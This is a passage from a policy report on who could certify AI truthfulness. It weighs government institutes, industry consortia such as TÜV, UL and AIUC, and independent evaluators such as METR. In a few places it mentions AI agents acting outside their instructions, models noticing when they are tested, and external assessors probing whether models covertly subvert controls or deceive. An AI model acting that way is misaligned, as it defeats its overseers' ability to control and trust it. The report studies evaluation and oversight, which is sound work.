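Congress has considered increasing CAISI's funding. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would establish CAISI by statute, let it license private verifiers and provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill later that month to establish the centre by statute and authorise its funding. Authorisation only permits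 Congress to spend the money, and in November the allocation was still $10 million.

An institute's access to models depends on its agreements with developers. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements in 2026 and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release. The agreements seem to work reasonably well. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI compared the Chinese model with versions of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models that ordinary customers cannot get. Their outer safeguards were switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A truthfulness tester, however, would mostly want the exact product that the public uses, with its filters and search tool running.

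### The AI Security Institute in Britain

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. In 2025 it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That February the government changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, two subjects that a truthfulness certifier could hardly avoid.

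The institute also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. In 2024 it listed what good testing requires, including a version of the model without its usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, regular talks with the developer's own testers, and enough time before release. It also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests. That guarantee may matter most for testing truthfulness, because a developer that records the questions can train its next model on them. Developers don't always provide early access. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the model's public release in March 2025.

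Despite its narrow mission, the institute has taken part in one of the largest measurements of AI accuracy so far. With several universities, it ran experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The experiments mainly tested how persuasive the models were, but the researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and judged about 81 percent more accurate than not. Techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

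The researchers used a language model with web search to rate the claims. Hiring human experts to do this would have cost about $28 million at the rates assumed earlier for a certifier's own panel. Automated rating therefore looks like the only affordable way to check this many claims, but a certifier that relied on it would be using one fallible model to judge another. The certifier would need human experts to recheck a sample, especially in fields where both models might have learned the same mistake.

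### Singapore's guidance on hallucination

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money and has no regulatory powers. The work most directly related to truth comes from a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. In 2025 the agency published draft guidance, called a starter kit, for testing applications built on language models. It covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

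Testing an application is much easier than testing a general model. An insurer's chatbot should give answers that match the insurer's policy documents, so the tester already has most of an answer key and needs experts in only one field. But the result applies only to that chatbot, and the same model may do badly at a hospital.

The agency and its AI Verify Foundation also ran a pilot that paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that had deployed such applications. Two lessons were that ready-made test data seldom fits the application at hand and that language models can help with grading if testers use them carefully. The guidance is voluntary and leads to no certificate, but it is the only work by the three countries that treats ordinary false answers as a risk companies should routinely test for.

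### How CAISI graded DeepSeek

CAISI has come closest to giving an official public verdict on whether named models repeat falsehoods. In September 2025 it evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study Chinese models. Most of the 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measured skills such as programming, but one covered "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

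The test measured agreement with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In a later report, CAISI defined its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answer aligns with. For example, an answer that aligned with one of a question's five talking points would score 20 percent.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American ones. The underlying percentages were small. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives V3.1's rate as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The fourfold figure therefore exaggerates the difference for English-speaking users, since V3.1's rate was roughly double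 the American rate in English and at least four times the American rate in Chinese.

CAISI repeated the test that November on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The model aligned with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the question set by then, so these scores can't be compared with those in the first report. Both evaluations show that a certificate based on English answers alone could badly mislead people who use the model in Chinese.

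Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the first report a political hit piece. Hartford develops uncensored open models and his essay is a polemic, but two of his complaints are serious. CAISI did not test American models for American bias, and it relied partly on private benchmarks that outsiders could not reproduce. The second problem is hard to avoid because published tests soon end up in training data. A certifier could partly address it by letting an independent panel inspect the questions confidentially.

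*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) partly tests the first complaint. It put 100 China-sensitive questions and 100 questions on sensitive American politics to DeepSeek-R1 and other models, and measured how far each model's answers strayed from those of a comparison group. R1's answers strayed on the Chinese questions, while no model's answers strayed significantly on the American ones. But most of the comparison models were Western, so the study could not detect a bias they all shared. CAISI's choice of American models as its reference has the same weakness. The study also found that R1's answers did not stray on the Chinese questions when Amazon's cloud service hosted it, so even a certificate that named the model could be wrong for some of the model's users.

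Some of the slant that CAISI measured may come from Chinese-language training text, which American developers use too. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing that favoured the Chinese state in about 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of answers to English ones. Every model tested shifted in the same direction, by a similar amount across model families. Fortune (2026) reported that when researchers compared American models' answers to the same political questions in both languages, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Training text can't account for the whole gap between Chinese and American models on CAISI's test, though, because the American models scored so low.

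A low score on this test is also weak evidence of truthfulness. A model could avoid every CCP talking point and still get the dates, the death tolls and the law wrong. The test had no matching list of false claims that the US government would like people to believe, and a Commerce Department office seems very unlikely to publish one. An accurate account of the Tiananmen killings would probably pass the American test but fail China's pre-release test. The American test is right in this case, but each government designed its test around the other's falsehoods or its own embarrassments.

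Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's scientists may have done careful work, but the official above them presented it as a reason to buy American. CAISI's published evaluations of two later Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, contain no narrative test. A certifier could not change what it measures from one model to the next like this, because buyers could not compare the results.

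### An institute as the certifier

The best argument for letting a government institute grant truthfulness certificates is that it is publicly funded. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private testers who need repeat business from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable results. An institute keeps its budget whether a model passes or fails, and no company can outbid another for its services.

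A safety institute also has rare technical skills, which matter because small details of a test can change the result. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that the developer recommended. CAISI also reproduced some of the developer's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. A panel of doctors or lawyers could grade a model's answers very well without knowing that either step was necessary. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a certifier needs more skill.

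Security clearances are a much weaker argument for government institutes, since a truthfulness test needs little secret material. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for clearances even in biology, where developers can write many useful tests without them.

The biggest practical obstacle is that institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Suppose CAISI refuses a company a certificate in March, then needs its unreleased model in May to test whether it can help build a weapon. The company could delay, offer a shorter testing period or let the agreement lapse. CAISI would therefore be tempted to judge everyday errors leniently to protect access that might prevent a catastrophe. A law that compelled access would remove the problem, but without one, making the same institute responsible for certification and safety testing could make it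 worse at both.

Institutes also lack most of the necessary subject knowledge. They hire mainly for security and machine learning, and their work doesn't require historians or tax lawyers. CAISI uses science questions with known answers, but these measure how much a model knows, not whether it admits what it doesn't know. Its private biology benchmark for GLM-5.2 measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, "not accuracy". An institute could hire outside experts, as CAISI does in its own fields. In October 2026, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark built through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But for truthfulness, outside experts would have to make nearly all the judgments, and the institute would mainly contribute its reputation.

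A government institute's certificate is less credible when the institute also promotes the AI industry. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March include spreading AI through the US economy and shaping international conditions to support the adoption of American AI. Certifying an American model would help with both, while refusing to certify it would hurt these efforts. Britain has a milder version of this conflict, since its 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered both the use of the company's technology in public services and the sharing of technical information with the UK institute.

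Politics has disrupted CAISI more than any conflict over a particular model has. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's head has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as relayed by Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

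Former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the resulting ABC News story feared that officials might change or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both outcomes are plausible for weapons tests, where the White House and the testers usually want the same thing. Being closer to the president would harm a truthfulness certificate, because some of the questions would be about the president.

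Congress could give the centre a protected budget and a clearer mission. Under the June draft, however, the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress has had little power to protect such an official from dismissal. Britain's institute has been more stable and has had far more money, but ministers also changed its purpose without needing a vote in Parliament.

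### Methods, secret questions and spot checks

CAISI's troubles in 2026 suggest that its work on testing methods survives political pressure better than its public reports on named models. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The chemistry benchmark still came out two months later, and NIST has since asked for comments, until February 2027, on the centre's draft guide to testing how much AI helps people carry out tasks. This pattern makes sense, since a guide to sampling doesn't embarrass anyone, but one year is thin evidence.

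An institute would be well suited to developing test methods. The UK institute offers Inspect, free software for running AI tests, and CAISI, its US counterpart, used it to test both DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. A truthfulness scheme would need similar shared tools for drawing samples, checking automated graders against human experts and reporting margins of error. Outside statisticians could inspect these tools, so a biased method would be easier to spot than a biased answer about an election.

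An institute could also keep the secret questions. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, the developer's figures showed it matching American models about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. The developer may have chosen flattering tests, or the model's training data may have included public questions. Secret questions help with both problems. An institute already has secure computers, and it can run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without sending the developer any questions. For closed models, it would need the no-logging guarantees that the UK institute asked for.

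Subject experts outside government should write the questions and answers, and the institute should have no power to edit them. Otherwise the institute would become an official judge of truth, the same role that makes a regulatory agency such a risky choice.

A government AI safety institute could also check a certifier's work by rerunning a random tenth of its tests on the same version of the model. If the institute got a noticeably different error rate, the certifier would have to explain the difference. The institute would need technical skill and access to the model but little knowledge of medicine or history, because it would be checking the procedure, not the experts' judgments. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest related jobs for public bodies, including accrediting outside testers and helping them get access from AI companies.

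A government institute can do this work only if future governments let it. If CAISI held the only copy of the test questions and a new commerce secretary closed the institute, certification would stop until someone wrote another set. A university or another country's institute should therefore hold a second copy and have the right to continue testing.

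## Industry consortia

A government institute has to ask developers for access to their unreleased models. An industry consortium would get access more easily because the developers would own it. In a consortium, companies in the same trade fund a shared body, agree on a standard, and lend the engineers and data to test against it. The body then certifies its members' products and sometimes those of other companies. This arrangement could produce flattering certificates, but businesses also founded the bodies behind TÜV and UL, two of the world's best-known safety marks, and both seem to have worked.

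### Boiler owners and fire insurers

In 1865, a boiler explosion at a Mannheim brewery killed one man and injured four others. The boiler was short of water, over pressure and badly maintained, according to *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015). In January 1866, more than twenty local entrepreneurs founded a society to inspect and insure boilers. They copied the Manchester Steam Users Association, which TÜV Nord calls the first technical inspection association in the world. Hamburg's boiler operators and shipping companies founded their own association in 1869, and similar bodies across Germany later became the TÜV organisations. The voluntary inspections were so successful that the authorities stopped doing their own, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*.

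Germany had 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, so the rate fell from 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. TÜV Rheinland, a successor of the associations, reports these figures and credits inspection for the fall. Better boiler design probably contributed too.

In the United States, fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters' Laboratories (UL). William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, opened it in 1894 with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

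By 1914 UL had inspectors at about 1,000 factories. In a speech that year, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill called it a fallacy to judge a product by testing one sample. UL's inspectors compared each factory's output with the sample the laboratory had approved, and for some industries UL also retested goods after months or years of use. A truthfulness certifier could do the same by questioning a certified system through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer.

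TÜV began with German boiler owners and UL with American insurers, not with manufacturers. A boiler explosion could destroy the owners' premises, and the insurers had to pay for fires, so lenient inspections would have cost both groups money.

### Who pays for a false answer

A consortium of AI developers would lack the incentive that kept the boiler associations strict, because the harm from a chatbot's errors falls on others. A wrong drug dose hurts the patient, and a person who relies on an invented court case has to explain it to the judge. The developer may lose a subscriber, but only if the user notices the error, and false answers are much easier to miss than boiler explosions. The consortium's members would want a certificate that reassures buyers, but would gain little from making it hard to get.

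Companies that use AI to serve their customers buy the technology and pay for at least some of its failures. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline also incurred legal fees, bad press and a loss of goodwill, according to Foley's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*. Airlines, banks and hospitals therefore resemble the boiler owners of Mannheim more closely than AI developers do.

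As a hypothetical example, suppose a hundred companies use the same AI model for customer service, and its false answers cost each of them $10,000 a year. If certification helped them find a model with half the errors, each would save $5,000 a year. Expert ratings for one system would cost about $300,000 on the assumptions used earlier. No single company would pay that, but a hundred could share it for $3,000 each. If customers bore four-fifths of the losses, however, each company would save only $1,000, and the group would have no financial reason to commission the test.

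Liability law could shift more of the losses onto companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, take TÜV as their model and suggest that insurers charge less to companies that undergo credible outside assessment. They argue that this will work only if the law clearly assigns responsibility for harm, because AI risks can be systemic and global. They focus mostly on severe risks, but everyday falsehoods pose a similar problem for insurers. Unlike a boiler explosion, which does not set off others, a mistake in a popular model can reach thousands of insured companies on the same day.

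### The developers' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it. The Forum mostly works on extreme risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. It publishes reports on how its members manage those risks, but it does not certify models.

Its 2025 report on third-party assessment gives three reasons to bring in outsiders: they can confirm the developer's own results, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. For truthfulness, outsiders might confirm results by rerunning the developer's accuracy tests, or test the model independently by writing new questions. A certificate would need new questions, because the developer may have chosen tests its model does well on.

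Under the report's approach, developers decide when to engage assessors and how deep the assessment goes, and they should provide "only the minimum information necessary". That rule may be sensible for protecting model weights, which a truthfulness tester doesn't need. But a developer could also use it to withhold logs of real conversations, which would show how often ordinary users get false answers.

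The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out assessments and that, without technical standards, their results are hard to compare. It wants accreditation for assessors and lasting funding, and Koivula and Tlaie have proposed that the Forum seed a pooled fund. However, the Forum's report excludes general tests of model performance, so it offers a truthfulness certifier useful advice on procedure but no standard to apply.

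### Grades from hidden prompts

MLCommons, a nonprofit engineering consortium, comes closer to being a certifier. Its members include chipmakers, AI developers and universities, and it became known for testing how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how safely language models respond to hazardous prompts. A working group from companies, universities and civil society developed it.

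AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories, including violent crime, hate, defamation and specialised advice. A set of AI evaluators judges whether each response breaks the rules for its category. MLCommons then compares the model's violation rate with that of a reference system based on smaller open models. A model is graded "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Poor" if its rate is more than three times the reference rate. A model earns the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its responses break the rules.

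Grading systems against a reference system would suit the negligence standard, which judges a system against the AI of its time. MLCommons could make grading stricter by choosing a better reference system, without rewriting its rules. But if every model repeated the same popular myth, the reference system would too, and none would lose marks. A truthfulness scheme would therefore also need a fixed limit, like the one AILuminate sets for its top grade.

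MLCommons publishes about half of its benchmark prompts for practice and keeps the other half secret for official grading. Developers also cannot see the evaluators in advance. This makes it harder to train a model to pass, even for a company that helps fund the benchmark. But secrecy does not stop members from influencing which hazards the benchmark covers or where the grade boundaries fall, and a company that wanted an easier test would probably try to change those first.

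AILuminate does not measure general accuracy, so a model could get every date in European history wrong and still earn the top grade. To certify truthfulness, MLCommons would have to write new questions and recruit subject experts, but it already has much of the infrastructure it would need.

### The health laboratories that never opened

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, once promoted a nationwide network of laboratories to check medical AI. The plan made technical sense because hospitals have patient records to test against and doctors who can spot a bad answer. But the organisations best able to run such laboratories are large, and some develop or sell medical AI themselves, so a start-up might have needed a competitor's approval.

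Fierce Healthcare reported as the industry headed into 2026 that the plan was "no longer in the works". Several smaller schemes have appeared instead. URAC, a healthcare accreditor, reviews how organisations manage AI, but not the tools' code. About ten organisations signed up in the first months. URAC's chief executive said that organisations won't seek accreditation until regulators require it, and regulators won't require it until many organisations have it. A truthfulness certifier would probably face the same problem.

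The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, has a standard for AI that makes health predictions. Companies declare their own compliance, and the association doesn't know how many use the standard. The standard also excludes generative AI, which is the kind a truthfulness certifier would mostly test.

In one encouraging case, the association quickly tightened its standard for step counters in wearable devices because companies complained that it was too easy. Makers of accurate step counters presumably wanted a test that their cheaper rivals would fail. The best AI developers might want a strict truthfulness test for the same reason, at least while they expected to pass it.

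### An insurer that certifies

The scheme most like early UL comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents (systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds) and sells insurance for them. AIUC is a private company, but its standard, AIUC-1, has some features of a consortium standard. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against AIUC-1, says a group of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed it.

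AIUC-1 addresses false answers directly. The July 2026 version, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, has three requirements on hallucination:

- The company must have safeguards, such as fact-checking, citations or warnings on uncertain answers.
- Outside experts must test for hallucinations at least every three months.
- The company must have a written plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss.

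An unofficial copy of the standard, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, lists the quarterly tests as mandatory. A separate requirement covers quarterly tests for deception and other harmful outputs. The hallucination requirements set no maximum rate of false answers, so a company could meet them as written by testing on schedule, recording the results and working on the failures, even if its agent was often wrong. AIUC may apply a pass mark when it runs its own tests, but buyers would need to know what that mark is.

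According to AIUC, accredited auditors check a company's safeguards and paperwork, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate. But Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the auditor decides whether to issue it. A truthfulness scheme would need to be clearer about who is responsible for that decision.

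ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if AIUC spread them evenly. If an agent's true hallucination rate were 1 percent, 417 tests could estimate it only to within about one percentage point. That many tests can identify an agent that hallucinates often, but they are too few to rank agents that rarely do. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, took four weeks to certify an agent built on ElevenLabs' platform.

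ElevenLabs also helps write the standard's requirements for voice agents. It probably knows more about how such agents fail than most outside auditors, but it would benefit from requirements that its product already meets. AIUC can update the standard every quarter, far faster than a regulator could. A consortium that certified truthfulness could have the same expertise and speed, and the same conflict of interest.

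Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes a larger conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, because losses on certified agents would directly hurt AIUC financially.

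The reply is good if AIUC bears a large share of the losses. Its policies cover up to $50 million, but it says other insurers back them, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC could profit from certifying many agents and lose fairly little when one fails. The other insurers would then have the stronger reason to demand strict tests, much as fire insurers did in Chicago. They would also need enough expertise to notice a weak test.

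AIUC's links to Anthropic would matter more if it certified general models. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's early investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC's chief executive also used to work at Anthropic. These links don't show bias, but they would look bad if AIUC ever graded Anthropic's models against OpenAI's.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC on a certification that would review the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA also governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of how companies protect data. The AICPA's involvement could give the scheme some of the independent authority that AIUC lacks, though accountants have no special skill in judging whether a chatbot's medical answers are correct.

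### Rivals and antitrust law

An antitrust case from the boiler trade is also a warning to consortia. In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. One of its executives sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped draft an enquiry to the committee, whose reply suggested that a device made by a small competitor, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

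Large AI developers could exclude rivals from a truthfulness scheme without lying about anyone's product. They could require every system to check its answers against expensive licensed databases, or choose to test subjects in which their own models do well. A $300,000 test that is a trivial expense for Google would also be a serious one for a start-up. Basing fees on revenue and letting non-members apply on the same terms as members would help.

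The threat of lawsuits can also weaken a standard. A consortium that refuses to certify a member's competitor has to show that it had good reasons, so it may find it safer to pass nearly everyone. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit run their pooled fund, partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems. A truthfulness consortium could likewise leave its certification decisions to people no member employs.

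### Making a trade body strict

UL had an early version of this safeguard. Its reports needed the approval of a council of 22 experts from the United States and Canada, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. An AI consortium could give similar power to doctors, librarians and consumer groups, perhaps through the separate voting chambers that some multistakeholder bodies use. One or two outside seats on a large board would change little, because the consortium's members could outvote them.

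The consortium should publish its methods, including how it set its pass mark, and its refusal rate, so that buyers can see whether it has ever refused a member. The test questions would have to stay secret, ideally held by someone outside the consortium, because engineers on loan from a developer will eventually return to it and could take their knowledge of the questions with them.

These measures might still not persuade people who distrust technology companies. However careful the testing, a certificate from the makers of chatbots would probably carry little weight with someone who believes chatbots are biased against them. Private bodies can also come under political control. The Nazi regime put Germany's boiler associations under central state control in 1936, and they regained their autonomy only after the war.

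Making an insurer pay when a certified system fails comes closest to restoring the incentive behind TÜV and UL. It would work best where someone can prove that a false answer caused a loss, as with a wrong refund or a misread contract. A student who learns a false version of history has no claim, so the insurer would have no financial reason to test history strictly. An insured certificate should therefore list the subjects the insurance covers, and the consortium would need other funding to test the rest.

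## Independent nonprofits and private evaluators

An independent evaluator tests a developer's systems, or checks its claims about them, without belonging to any developer. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Others are companies, such as Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. None of the three issues truthfulness certificates, but the two companies already publish scores that come close to measuring truthfulness. METR has tested how much an outsider working inside a developer can learn and publish.

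Calling an evaluator "independent" mostly means that no developer owns it. It may still need a developer's money, models or permission to publish.

### What evaluators still need from developers

Fees are the most obvious kind of dependence, because they make a tester want repeat business. METR is funded by donations instead, though AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the small units of text they charge customers for. A truthfulness certifier could easily refuse free tokens. If each answer used 10,000 tokens at an assumed price of $30 per million, 5,000 answers would cost $1,500, compared with the $300,000 for expert ratings.

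Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate and attack-test Anthropic's models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, which could pay for a truthfulness certifier many times over. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, and a damning report on a popular model could reduce demand for that service. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

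A developer can also withdraw access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it and partly because METR has too few staff. A truthfulness certifier would depend less on the developer once a model was on sale, since anyone can open an account. Before release, it would rely on the developer's goodwill, as METR does.

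Personal ties are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that bind accountants. The comparison is fair, but accountancy has many more qualified people to choose from than AI safety does. A truthfulness certifier would have the same problem with the engineers it employed, but much less of it with doctors, librarians and tax lawyers.

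Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This rule wouldn't cover an evaluator that the company might buy. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI might make another offer, which could give Goodfire's owners a financial reason to please OpenAI even if they hold none of its shares.

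### The access agreements of 2026

Developers have let outsiders test models for years. *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates OpenAI's practice to the launch of GPT-4. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further and give outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in October that METR staff had started work on those terms. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Goodfire, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers.

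The agreements differ a good deal. The table compares the three whose terms are easiest to set side by side.

| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Scope | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
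| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports | One report, with nothing on unreleased models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

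Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's two remaining assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will search for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. This seems right, because an assessor that writes mainly for the company it assesses is closer to a consultant than to an independent evaluator.

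Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about money. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desk space. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

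OpenAI can delay publication too. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published their findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods, conflict disclosures, and cooling-off periods for staff.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes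 it some other way. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### What redaction did to METR's findings

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but METR's largest published project there shows how much a developer can still remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but used free tokens. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

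For that project Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help competitors. A British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted text. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

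Redaction does not always remove this much important information. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases marked in the text. The redactions also did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

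So METR could publish an awkward conclusion, but outsiders had to take much of it on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is the wrong way to begin. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might escape human control, and Cotra thinks a field cannot develop standards if it must rely on judgments that outsiders cannot examine.

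Most of the evidence about truthfulness consists of questions and answers, which can be published without exposing a developer's trade secrets. A chatbot's wrong drug dose, for example, reveals nothing about its architecture or how much computing went into its training. Each year, a certifier could publish a sample of failed answers to questions it no longer uses, and any pharmacist could check the ones about drug doses. The certifier's contract with a developer should rule out redacting the error rate, the sample size or the failed answers.

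### What a truthfulness certifier would need instead

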